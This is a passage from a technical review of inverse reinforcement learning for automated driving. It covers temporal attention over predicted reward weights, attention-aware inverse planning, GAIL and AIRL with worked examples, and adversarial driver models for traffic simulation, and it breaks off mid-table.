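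### Mixing the last ten predictions

Training then moves to a second stage, *temporal attention*. For each of the last ten cycles, the network keeps the context vector and the reward function predicted from it. The ten context vectors pass through a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that carries a running memory from one step to the next and learns what to keep in it. Four fully connected layers and a softmax convert the result into ten weights w_h, one for each recent cycle. The reward function for the next cycle is the mixture

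R(t+1) = Σ_h w_h R(h).

The planner's reward is linear, so mixing reward functions means mixing their weights. This stage trains on the maximum entropy gradient of cycle t+1, when the planner will use the mixture. This removes the one-cycle mismatch in the Driving Style Encoder's training.

The network detects a context switch by learning which patterns in the context vectors call for concentrating temporal attention on the newest cycle, which lets the weights change almost at once. Evenly spread attention reproduces the plain average and keeps the weights steady. No part of the network outputs "switch" or "no switch".

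In an invented example, a car has been following a slow vehicle, and its planner uses two cost weights, one on distance from the lane centre and one on lack of progress. The weights predicted in nine old cycles were (2.0, 0.5), which favour staying in the lane. Those predicted in the newest cycle were (0.4, 1.6), which favour getting ahead. Staying in the lane has feature values of 0 for distance and 1.0 for lack of progress. Changing lanes has values of 0.6 and 0.2.

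| Reward for the next cycle | Weight on distance from lane centre | Weight on lack of progress | Cost of staying | Cost of changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prediction | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Plain average of ten cycles | 1.84 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| Attention of 0.8 on the newest cycle | 0.72 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| Newest prediction | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.56 |

With the plain average, the car stays behind the slow vehicle. If later cycles repeat the newest prediction, the average needs five of these cycles, about a second, before a lane change scores better than staying behind. With an attention weight of 0.8 on the newest cycle, the planner changes lanes at once. This faster response is an advantage only if the newest prediction is right. If the prediction is a one-cycle error, the attention network starts an unwanted lane change that the plain average would have prevented.

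The mixture always stays within the range of its recent predictions, because the softmax weights are positive and add up to 1. In the example, the weight on distance must lie between 0.4 and 2.0, whatever the LSTM computes. The two weights also move together along a straight line between the old prediction and the new one, so the mixture can't combine a high weight on lane-centring with a high weight on progress. This prevents the temporal network from producing extreme weights. But if another car cuts in and the right weight on proximity is higher than any of the last ten predictions, temporal attention can't produce that weight until the trajectory attention network predicts it.

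The scale of the predictions also matters. A reward of (0.04, 0.16) ranks all candidates in the same order as (0.4, 1.6). But if the newest prediction had been (0.04, 0.16), attention of 0.8 on it would have produced a mixture of about (0.43, 0.23), and the car would have stayed in its lane. The prediction with the most attention therefore does not always determine what the car does.

Ten cycles are also short compared with a lane change. About two seconds into the manoeuvre, the mixture can only use predictions made during it. From then on, temporal attention can smooth the differences between predictions, but it can't keep the weights that started the lane change, so the mixture will drift if the predictions gradually drift.

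### Laps of a simulated oval

The Hamburg experiment had left out moving traffic, so Rosbach and colleagues built a simulated oval course with several lanes and up to 15 other vehicles. These started at 25 to 35 km/h, while the test car had a target speed of 70 km/h, so it constantly had to follow, pass or merge into small gaps. Four checkpoints alternated between inner and outer lanes to force lane changes. The course also had several exits and, in two places, stop signs across all lanes.

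The demonstrator was another planner. It combined one reward function, which an expert had tuned by hand, with a separate selection stage that chose the final trajectory. The selection stage grouped the candidates by manoeuvre and used additional features, including progress along the route. Rosbach and colleagues recorded the demonstrator's driving, then switched off the selection stage and the additional features, so the network had to reproduce the demonstrator's choices using only a linear reward on 15 features.

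The demonstrator had a single hand-tuned reward function, so a change in the reward weights predicted by the network needn't correspond to a change in the demonstrator's. The predicted weights may change to compensate for the missing selection stage. This is still a context switch in the sense that different weights best explain the driving, but it isn't evidence that the method recovers changes in a driver's preferences.

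Training used one hour of driving, or about 17,000 planning cycles. The comparison included a single linear reward, the Driving Style Encoder, and a smaller variant of the encoder that replaces the fully connected layers with more convolutions. All three used a plain average of their weights over ten cycles, which makes no difference for the single linear reward because its weights never change.

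The table gives average results on a separate test set. Expected distance is the same measure as in the Hamburg training runs. *Optimal policy distance*, also used for the Hamburg test segments, is the distance between the planner's best candidate and the demonstration. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Expected distance | Optimal policy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear reward | 15 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
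| Convolutional variant of the earlier network | 18.7 million | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| Earlier network (Driving Style Encoder) | 22.6 million | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| Trajectory and temporal attention | 4.55 million | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Trajectory and temporal attention, with the extra loss | 4.55 million | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the weights vary at all, since the earlier network already reduced the optimal policy distance by 24% compared with the single linear reward. This reduction is better evidence against fixed weights than the Hamburg tests, because it comes from test data and the linear reward was not specialised for one type of situation.

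Attention then improved on the earlier network by 2%, or by 8% with the extra loss. These percentages may understate the gain, because some distance from the recorded path is unavoidable. The planner's candidates rarely match that path exactly, and its search is partly random. If the unavoidable distance were 0.06, for example, the improvement from 0.088 to 0.081 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error. But Rosbach and colleagues give no results from repeated training runs, so a difference this small could partly be luck.

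The saving in size is much clearer, since the attention network has about a fifth as many parameters as the earlier network and imitates the demonstrator at least as well. The saving comes from trajectory attention, which replaces the large layers that took in every candidate. The trajectory attention network alone has 2.94 million parameters, and its expected distance in validation was about 0.07, close to the earlier network's.

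The contribution of temporal attention is much less clear. The test results don't include trajectory attention combined with a plain average, the comparison that would isolate the effect of temporal attention. The average distances also reveal little about steadiness, because two methods could have the same average distance even if one changed its weights smoothly and the other alternated between two sets. A direct test would measure how much the weights vary during a lane change and how soon they respond to a stop sign, but Rosbach and colleagues report neither.

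They acknowledge that evaluating persistence requires closed-loop driving, and they provide a video of the network controlling the car on the oval, with charts of the predicted reward weights and the temporal attention. The planner always executed the candidate with the highest reward, with no separate collision check to overrule it. Passing slower traffic this way is impressive, particularly after one hour of training data. But a video can't establish how often the car succeeds, and they report no counts of collisions, completed laps or missed stop signs. The experiment therefore shows good imitation of one planner in playback and at least some successful driving in closed loop. It doesn't test whether the network can learn from people or work on another course.

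### From mixing predictions to penalising changes

Rosbach reports no new measurements of the attention network in the thesis, but is more cautious there about some of the network's parts. The extra loss did not significantly change the expected distance or the gap in reward between the candidates and the demonstration. Its only visible benefit is a lower optimal policy distance in the test results. Rosbach describes the thesis's hybrid approaches as still in the early stages of development, and suggests keeping expert-tuned weights as a backup for when the learned reward selects inappropriate behaviour.

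Rosbach also proposes replacing the temporal part with a transformer. Transformers had largely replaced recurrent networks, and they can relate all the steps in a sequence to each other directly. A transformer could predict the new weights itself instead of mixing old reward functions, so its predictions would not have to stay within the range of the last ten. *Temporal regularisation* during training would discourage abrupt changes, and how steady the predictions are would depend on the strength chosen for it.

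A later IRL method, which hasn't yet been tried on driving, already penalises change. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) learn a small set of reward functions, one for each intention, and train a recurrent network to estimate from the history which intention is active at each step. Two penalties discourage rapid changes in those estimates. On recordings of mice in a maze, where three intentions corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring, the method predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier one that uses a fixed window of history. Sheng and colleagues set both penalties to zero in their other experiments, on a grid world and on robot arms, so the right amount of smoothing seems to depend on the task.

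Their grid world shows a kind of switch that the Volkswagen network would not detect. The simulated agent becomes more likely to give up on its goal each time it runs into a barrier, so its next intention depends on a count of past failures that no single observation reveals. Similarly, a driver might lose patience after two minutes behind a truck. The road may look the same by then as it did at the start, and a ten-cycle history covers only the last two seconds. Sheng and colleagues' recurrent network can carry information over a whole recording, but their method needs a finite list of states and a known or estimated model of the dynamics, so it is hard to apply to continuous driving.

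### What the driver noticed

Trajectory and temporal attention are steps in a network's calculation and don't measure what a driver looked at or thought about. The Volkswagen network received no data on anyone's gaze, and a computer program produced its driving demonstrations on the oval.

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a network's attention depends on its training objective. It compares three simulated drivers that had the same architecture and training data but different hand-written rewards. In the driver rewarded for following the route, 33.5% of attention went to the route's waypoints. The share was 16.4% when the reward also included terms for comfort, speed limits and time to collision, and 7.1% when it had no term for following the route. The 7.1% figure comes from only three scenes, while the others come from 50 each. All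 three drivers were about equally accurate, so the differences in attention didn't reflect large differences in how well they drove. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a network's decisions.

A human driver's attention also matters to IRL, because IRL normally assumes that drivers take everything relevant into account and so interprets a failure to notice something as a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the reward function is known and infers from the driving which objects the driver attends to.

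In their model, the driver picks a subset C of the objects in the scene and then drives as if nothing else were there. The probability of picking C is proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ_i λ_i n_i(C)).

V(C) is the total reward the driver can actually expect when planning with only those objects in mind. |C| is the number of objects, a simple measure of mental effort. The last term describes habits of attention, where n_i(C) is the number of objects of type i in the subset and λ_i is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. *Attention-aware inverse planning* means finding the biases λ that make the recorded driving most probable.

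With a bias of −10 for ice and an effort cost of 1, the driver will probably notice an ice patch only if noticing it improves the expected reward by more than 11. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' grid-world scenes, a driver with this bias drives over a harmless patch but avoids another where slipping could mean hitting a parked car. With a bias of −100, the driver crosses both patches and risks a crash.

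Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver by changing the reward. They simulated 100 drives with an ice bias of −10 in a different scene and gave the IRL method the true reward for everything except ice. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones, which makes a driver seek out ice rather than fail to notice it. It could also adjust the discount factor and the amount of random error. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed one, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

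The attention-aware method recovered the biases of simulated drivers well in many cases. It did worst with parked cars in the grid world, because hitting one carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to them almost regardless of bias. In ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, it recovered three biases concerning the relative motion of other vehicles from about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. The traffic was real, but a trained network controlled the simulated drivers, so the results don't yet show that the method works on people.

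If a driver follows a truck too closely for several seconds and then brakes, an IRL method with changing weights might infer a context switch, with a sudden increase in the penalty for closeness. But the driver may just have noticed the truck late. Banerjee and colleagues' current model can't distinguish between these explanations because it keeps the driver's attention fixed throughout an episode and takes the reward as given. They leave changing attention, and the joint inference of attention and reward, to future work.

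## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: a classifier that yields a reward

The Volkswagen networks depend on an engineer's list of features and a planner's list of candidate trajectories. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can work without either. It trains a *discriminator*, a network that distinguishes demonstrated driving from the model's driving, and turns the discriminator's output into a reward. But it needs a simulator, because the model has to drive before its driving can be compared with the recordings.

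The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In image generation, one network produces images, another estimates whether each image is real, and the two train against each other until the estimates are no better than guesses. For driving, a policy replaces the image generator.

### A policy, a simulator and a discriminator

Suppose that in one state behind the slow truck, the recorded drivers pass 60% of the time and follow 40%. An untrained policy, driving in simulation, passes 20% of the time. The discriminator receives one state-action pair at a time, from either source, and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the recordings.

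With equal amounts of recorded and simulated driving, the best possible output is

D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_sim),

where p_demo and p_sim are the frequencies of the pair in the two sources. If the state itself is equally common in both, passing gets D = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and following gets 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. A reward that rises with D therefore favours passing, and reinforcement learning makes the policy pass more often. The discriminator then trains on the new simulated driving, and its output for passing falls. When the policy also passes 60% of the time, both actions get 0.5 and neither network can improve.

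The frequencies also depend on how often each source reaches the state. If the policy drifts within a few metres of the truck, where the recorded drivers almost never went, every action there gets a low D. The policy can get more reward by avoiding such states, so training counteracts covariate shift. Behaviour cloning does not correct for this shift because it trains only on the states in the recordings.

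In maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward, an engineer picks the features, and training matches their averages. Rawat and Rust write that in adversarial IRL the discriminator selects which statistics to match, based on how informative they are in the data, and that this is why the method scales to problems with many dimensions.

### Small policy steps instead of a full planning problem

Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that many earlier IRL algorithms had to run reinforcement learning to completion after every change in the reward. Rosbach and colleagues avoid this by using stored candidates, but their method requires a planner that can produce good ones.

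Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, alternates between one gradient step for the discriminator and one limited step for the policy. This can work because IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to looking for a balance point where the policy is optimal for the reward and no change in the reward would separate the policy further from the demonstrator. Alternating small steps move toward that point without first finding the best policy for each poor reward along the way.

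The policy steps use *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. Without this limit, noise in the simulated driving could cause large, harmful changes to the policy.

Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much simulated experience as TRPO needed to train a policy on the true reward. The whole procedure therefore takes roughly as much simulation as solving one reinforcement learning problem, instead of one for each reward update. That is still a lot of simulated driving, and the simulator also has to model other road users accurately.

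### GAIL produces a policy and no reward

GAIL's discriminator can take any form. The policy's reward for a state-action pair is −log(1 − D), using the natural logarithm. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as high for simulated pairs, so their formulas differ.) Training pushes the policy's distribution over state-action pairs toward the demonstrator's.

Matching the recordings exactly would be a bad target, because a finite set of recordings leaves out almost every possible state-action pair and the policy would have to avoid all the missing ones. A neural discriminator gives similar outputs for similar pairs, so the policy can take an action close to a recorded one without a large penalty.

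Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained the demonstrator policies on the true reward. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random actions score zero. It matched the demonstrator on the humanoid with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on one task, a simulated reaching arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

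They also compared GAIL with two methods that used linear rewards and the same amount of simulated experience. On a four-legged "ant", both linear methods did worse than random actions. This is fairly strong evidence that a flexible reward helps, at least when nobody has designed the features carefully.

But GAIL doesn't produce a reward that a planner could use, so its users keep the policy and discard the discriminator. If training succeeds, D is 0.5 for every pair, so every action gets the same reward of 0.69, and a planner would score passing and tailgating equally. Stopping training earlier doesn't help, because the discriminator then distinguishes the demonstrator from one half-trained policy.

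### Filling in the policy's own probability

The best discriminator output depends on p_demo and p_sim. The policy already computes the probability of each action it takes, so *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proposed inserting this known value into the discriminator's formula. The network then has to estimate only p_demo.

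They worked with whole trajectories and proved that the result is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL with Z, the sum over all possible trajectories, estimated by sampling. The policy's simulated drives serve the same purpose as the Volkswagen planner's candidates. Unlike a fixed sampler, the policy keeps improving, so a growing share of its samples comes from the plausible driving that contributes most to the sum. The calculation also divides by each sample's probability under the policy, which corrects for duplicate trajectories like those that distorted the truck example.

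Finn and colleagues' paper was theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine implemented the whole-trajectory version in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and it learned very poorly because the discriminator overfitted. With 50 demonstrations, a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories has only 50 positive examples, each long and easy to memorise.

Their own method, AIRL, applies the same idea to single steps. The discriminator is

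D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, and f is a network's score for that state and action. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), the two denominators cancel and the reward becomes

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

Suppose the network's score for passing the truck is f = −0.5. Then exp(f) is about 0.61, close to the recorded drivers' 60%. In the table, f stays fixed and the policy varies.

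| Policy's probability of passing | D | Reward for passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | −0.28 |

The reward for passing shrinks as the policy passes more often and turns negative once it passes too often. If the recorded drivers had passed only 20% of the time, the discriminator would instead have lowered f to log 0.2, or about −1.61. The policy's probability of 0.20 would then already match the drivers' rate, giving D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.

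So AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5 everywhere, and the reward that trains its policy becomes constant. Unlike in GAIL, the 0.5 results from f and log π cancelling. Because log π is known, we can remove it and keep f, which still varies from action to action and which a planner can maximise.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in simulation and record its state-action pairs.
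2. Train the discriminator to classify recorded and simulated pairs, which changes f.
3. Compute the reward f − log π for the simulated pairs.
4. Update the policy to increase this reward, with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The −log π term rewards the policy for taking unlikely actions. Its average over the policy's driving is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f while otherwise staying as random as possible, as in maximum entropy IRL. Fu and colleagues also showed that the discriminator's gradient for f has the same form as the maximum entropy gradient. The two gradients match exactly only if the policy is already optimal for the current f, which small policy steps don't guarantee.

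Moving from trajectories to single steps also involves an approximation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that a true classifier for one moment of driving would have to account for every history that could have led to it. AIRL uses only that moment's contribution to the trajectory formula. Kang justifies this on the grounds that it gives suitable updates for both networks, not that the full classifier reduces to it.

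### The learned score is the log of the expert's policy

At the optimum, the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere. The discriminator's formula gives 0.5 only if exp(f) = π(a|s), so

f = log π_E(a|s),

where π_E is the expert's policy. For the recorded drivers, f is log 0.6 = −0.51 for passing and log 0.4 = −0.92 for following.

These numbers are also the expert's *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value. If Q is the total future reward after taking an action and V is the value of the state before choosing, a maximum entropy driver takes each action with probability exp(Q − V), so log π_E = Q − V. Passing, at −0.51, is therefore worth about 0.41 more than following, at −0.92, counting everything that happens afterwards.

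The learned f doesn't show why passing is worth more. One driver might enjoy overtaking, while another might dislike it but want to get home sooner. If both pass 60% of the time, AIRL gives them the same f. If a closure just ahead of the truck were about to stop all traffic, passing would save no time and the second driver would stay behind, but an f learned on the open road would still give passing the higher value. Under the original conditions, f is a valid reward because a driver who maximises it behaves like the expert. Fu and colleagues call it heavily "entangled" because it combines what the expert wanted with how the training environment worked.

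Kang adds that f contains no new information about the expert, since it is the log of the expert's choice probabilities. A perfect behaviour clone or a perfectly trained GAIL policy would give the same values. In practice, adversarial training may get closer to those probabilities from limited recordings by training the policy in simulation.

Even this result depends on the policy matching the expert and on the network being able to represent the optimal f. If training stops early, f also reflects differences in how often the policy and the expert visit each state. With the best discriminator for that policy, a state twice as common in the recordings as in the policy's driving adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score of every action there. A planner could then steer toward that state merely because the unfinished policy visited it too rarely.

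*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a later variant, addresses the related problem that adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee that f matches the true reward, so a policy that scores well on f may do badly on the task. It combines the discriminator's loss with a supervised loss based on expert data. Fu and colleagues themselves added a shaping term to f, meant to absorb the part that depends on the environment, and tested the remaining reward in an altered maze and on an ant with two disabled legs.

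### AIRL and GAIL on the original benchmarks

Fu and colleagues also checked whether learning a reward made imitation worse. They gave each method 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, then averaged each method's task scores (higher is better) over five runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | AIRL | AIRL, score from the state only | GAIL | Whole-trajectory version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
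| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | −10.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | −670.7 |

AIRL and GAIL each scored higher on two tasks, and Fu and colleagues consider the difference negligible. Ho and Ermon had argued that learning a reward first was an indirect and computationally demanding way to imitate, but here AIRL learned a reward without clearly imitating worse. AIRL did do worse when the learned reward could depend only on the state and not on the action. On Half-Cheetah, that restriction halved the score.

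These 2017 results don't show whether f captures the demonstrator's aims, because the policies were tested in the same environment they were trained in. Fu and colleagues compare this to testing on the training set.

Later studies often used AIRL as a baseline and reported that it imitated poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of this to the training method. They replaced TRPO with *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that reuses old simulated experience, which made imitation much more efficient. But according to their analysis, the same change leaves a trace of the learned policy in the reward, making the reward less suitable for new environments. They recommend proximal policy optimization when the aim is a reusable reward rather than imitation.

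### Keeping the two networks in step

Adversarial training is often unstable because each network's target moves whenever the other improves. If the discriminator is too strong, the reward can give the policy little to learn from. Suppose the recorded steering contains a faint sensor jitter that the simulator lacks. The discriminator can then identify nearly every simulated pair from the jitter alone, so a policy that has learned to pass sensibly scores almost as badly as one that tailgates.

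*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) reports that a stronger discriminator gives simulated drivers lower rewards, and adds random noise to the recorded actions to make them harder to distinguish from simulated ones. Low rewards also matter when a simulated drive can end early, because a driver that expects only penalties can increase its total reward by ending the drive.

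The size of these effects depends on how the method converts D into a reward:

| D | GAIL reward, −log(1 − D) | AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that AIRL's formula penalises actions the policy overuses as strongly as it rewards those the policy underuses. GAIL's formula mainly rewards the underused actions. Both rewards grow without limit as D approaches 1. Raising D from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the classification but adds 2.3 to the reward, so an overconfident discriminator can cause a huge policy update. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe a proof that GAIL's gradients can explode in this way when the policy is deterministic, and a simple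 remedy, capping the reward.

A weak discriminator is also a problem. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to language models, warns that one discriminator update per policy step can leave the reward noisy and easy to exploit. Its remedy includes several discriminator updates per policy step. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend several policy updates per discriminator step, because their discriminator overfitted. The right balance evidently depends on the task and needs tuning.

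Even when the policy and discriminator are well balanced during training, the learned reward can be hard to reuse. For example, an early policy might tailgate until the discriminator learns to score tailgating low. Once tailgating disappears from the simulated driving, later discriminator updates have no examples to keep its score low. The final policy drives well, but a planner that starts from scratch with the final f might learn to tailgate again. Fu and colleagues noticed this kind of forgetting and reduced it by including simulated driving from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data, which they describe as only a partial fix.

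The policy may also lose some of the variety in human driving. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, GAIL can fail to reproduce both. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the result as an average of the two, which here would mean driving into the obstacle. Finn and colleagues instead associate averaging with behaviour cloning, and expect adversarial training to reproduce some of the recorded manoeuvres and avoid paths between them. Their account seems more plausible when the discriminator works well, because it could easily identify a car heading for the middle. The policy might still always pass on the left, and traffic in a simulation built on it would then be less varied than real traffic.

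Some researchers avoid the adversarial game. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) argues that instability and sensitivity to training settings make it hard to recover a reward reliably. It belongs to a line of work that updates the reward and policy together to improve their fit to the demonstrations. D2-Imitation, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe, trains its discriminator once and then freezes it. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each transition that the frozen discriminator classifies as expert-like and 0 for any other. Training is more stable, but the reward no longer distinguishes a near miss from a crash if both fall below the classification threshold.

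## Adversarial reward learning applied to driver models

Researchers who apply adversarial methods to driving have mainly used them for *driver models*, programs that control the other road users in a traffic simulation. Developers use these simulations to test automated cars. Popular simulators typically move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or replay recorded tracks (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). The rules miss much of the variety in how people drive, and a replayed car can't respond to the car under test. A model trained on recordings might respond to that car and still drive like a person. However, some of the demonstrations in this research come from computer programs instead of people, and results based on them are weaker evidence that a model can imitate human drivers.

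### GAIL on recorded highway traffic

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAIL policy on human drivers from the NGSIM recordings of two Californian highways. The policy controlled one car at a time and chose its acceleration and turn rate ten times a second. Over ten-second drives, it stayed on the road and avoided collisions much better than behaviour cloning did, although cloning was more accurate for about the first two seconds. On straight road, the GAIL car alternated between slight left and right turns. The collision counts should be treated with some caution because the other cars mostly replayed their recordings, and even a rule-based driver that shouldn't collide at all crashed about as often as the best GAIL policy.

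A policy trained this way gets worse quickly when it controls many cars at once, because each car's errors disturb its neighbours. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reduced the problem by letting up to 100 simulated cars share one policy during training. They then added hand-set penalties to the adversarial reward: a large one for a collision or for leaving the road, and half as much for braking harder than 3 m/s². The penalties reduced all three behaviours and brought the cars closer to the recorded human trajectories. The human demonstrations again came from NGSIM data. For an experiment on driving styles, Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead used four types of rule-based simulated drivers as demonstrators, including aggressive and passive ones.

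### Lane changes learned from a rule-based expert

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied AIRL to lane changes on a simulated highway. The demonstrations came from a rule-based program with full access to the models that controlled the surrounding vehicles, information no human driver has. The policy chose among five actions, each of which specified a target gap in the traffic and whether to move sideways now. Ordinary controllers handled the steering and acceleration.

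Their *augmented AIRL* adds four hand-written terms, which they call semantic rewards:

- 15 for completing the lane change
- −30 for a crash
- −1 for entering another vehicle's safety margin
- 0.3 for moving sideways

Each term has a weight that starts at 1 and changes during training. The discriminator adds the weighted sum to the network's score f, so f + w·r replaces f in the AIRL formula, and the policy's reward becomes f + w·r − log π. If the policy crashes and the expert doesn't, the discriminator can separate them better by raising the weight on crashes. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the terms to the policy's reward alone, which helped only marginally. They suspect this was because the discriminator stayed the same while the policy improved.

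The table gives averages at the end of training. Total reward comes from a separate hand-designed function covering safety, efficiency and comfort. Decision steps run from the command to change lanes until the car completes the change, and changing steps cover only the sideways movement.

| Method | Success rate | Total reward | Decision steps | Changing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.46 | 14.89 | 129.8 | 54.9 |
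| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.41 | 15.11 | 122.4 | 56.3 |
| GAIL | 0.955 | 15.67 | 77.4 | 55.6 |
| AIRL | 0.99 | 17.58 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Augmented AIRL | 1.00 | 22.12 | 65.6 | 58.3 |
| Rule-based expert | 1.00 | 24.21 | 67.7 | 58.2 |

Augmented AIRL and plain AIRL had almost the same success rates. The hand-written terms had a larger effect on total reward and on the length of the sideways movement, although plain AIRL came closer to the expert on decision steps.

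Reinforcement learning alone had the lowest total reward, even though it trained on the same hand-written function used to calculate that score. It failed to find good driving under that function, and a better search might have succeeded. The demonstrations greatly helped the adversarial methods with this search. The 0.46 is therefore not evidence that a learned reward is better than a hand-written one.

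Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward could be useful for adapting to different environments, but they didn't test this by training a new policy on the finished reward or changing the road. The four weights would also be hard to interpret, because the network can offset changes in them. For example, a crash weight of 1 with no contribution from f gives the same score as a weight of 4/3 with an extra 10 from f.

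### One policy for every road user

Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Human-like Driving Policies from Real Interactive Driving Scenes* that, until then, adversarial imitation had produced realistic driving policies mainly on highways. Junctions and roundabouts have more varied layouts, and drivers there must work out who goes first.

A German line of research applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to driver models, starting with *Modeling Driver Behavior using Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sackmann, Bey and colleagues, 2022). It continued in 2024 with GraphAIRL, which represents the road and vehicles as a graph. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to predict how traffic would respond to an automated car's plans. In one simulated scene at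 an all-way stop, a car was turning right and an oncoming car was turning left into the same exit. The oncoming car gave way if the right-turning car proceeded, but went first if that car braked for five seconds. To predict traffic accurately, a model also has to reproduce tailgating and reckless driving, which a planner should not imitate.

The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, the model computes an action for every vehicle:

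1. It represents the lane markings and road edges within 30 m as chains of short straight lines. Each line has a start, an end, a type and a flag for whether it belongs to the vehicle's assigned route. The network condenses each chain, whatever its length, into a fixed-length list of numbers.
2. It turns the size, position, heading, speed and speed limit of each nearby vehicle into a list of the same length.
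3. *Cross-attention* compares the controlled vehicle's list with all the others, gives each a weight and adds up the weighted lists. Trajectory attention in the Volkswagen network produced a weighted sum in much the same way, but here the weights are specific to one vehicle.
4. A small network converts the result into a mean and a standard deviation for the acceleration and the steering angle, from which the model draws an action.

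The discriminator has nearly the same structure. It also receives the action, and it outputs the probability that the observation and action came from the recordings.

Every vehicle runs a copy of the same policy, and each training round pools the experience of about 880 vehicles. This allows the use of an ordinary single-driver learning algorithm, although each policy update also changes the traffic that every vehicle encounters. The model has no input for a driver's personal style, so two cars in identical situations draw their actions from the same distribution. All drivers therefore share one reward, like the average reward fitted to the Los Angeles drivers.

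During discriminator training, the group adds noise to the recorded actions. The noise has the same standard deviation as the policy's actions, which have to vary for exploration. It also keeps the discriminator from identifying recorded stationary vehicles by their acceleration and steering, which are set to exactly zero. The noise probably also hides how smoothly people steer and accelerate, so the policy can't learn from the discriminator to control the vehicle more finely than the noise allows.

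The group's next paper, *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, adds pedestrians and cyclists and changes the encoding. It describes each road user and each piece of the map in its own coordinates, then supplies the relative heading, direction and distance for each pair. The network encodes the map only once per simulation, instead of once for every vehicle at every step. This design handled up to 11.9 times as many vehicle steps per second as the older designs.

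### Far fewer collisions, slightly better positions

For the prediction study, the demonstrators were human drivers in the INTERACTION dataset, which consists of drone recordings of roundabouts, merges and junctions without traffic lights at 11 locations. Konstantinidis and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists. In the test, the learned policy controlled every vehicle in a scene for ten seconds. They trained each method seven times and averaged the results:

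| Method | Position error after 10 s | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 14.35 m | 10.61% | 5.88% |
| AIRL | 13.63 m | 0.65% | 0.23% |

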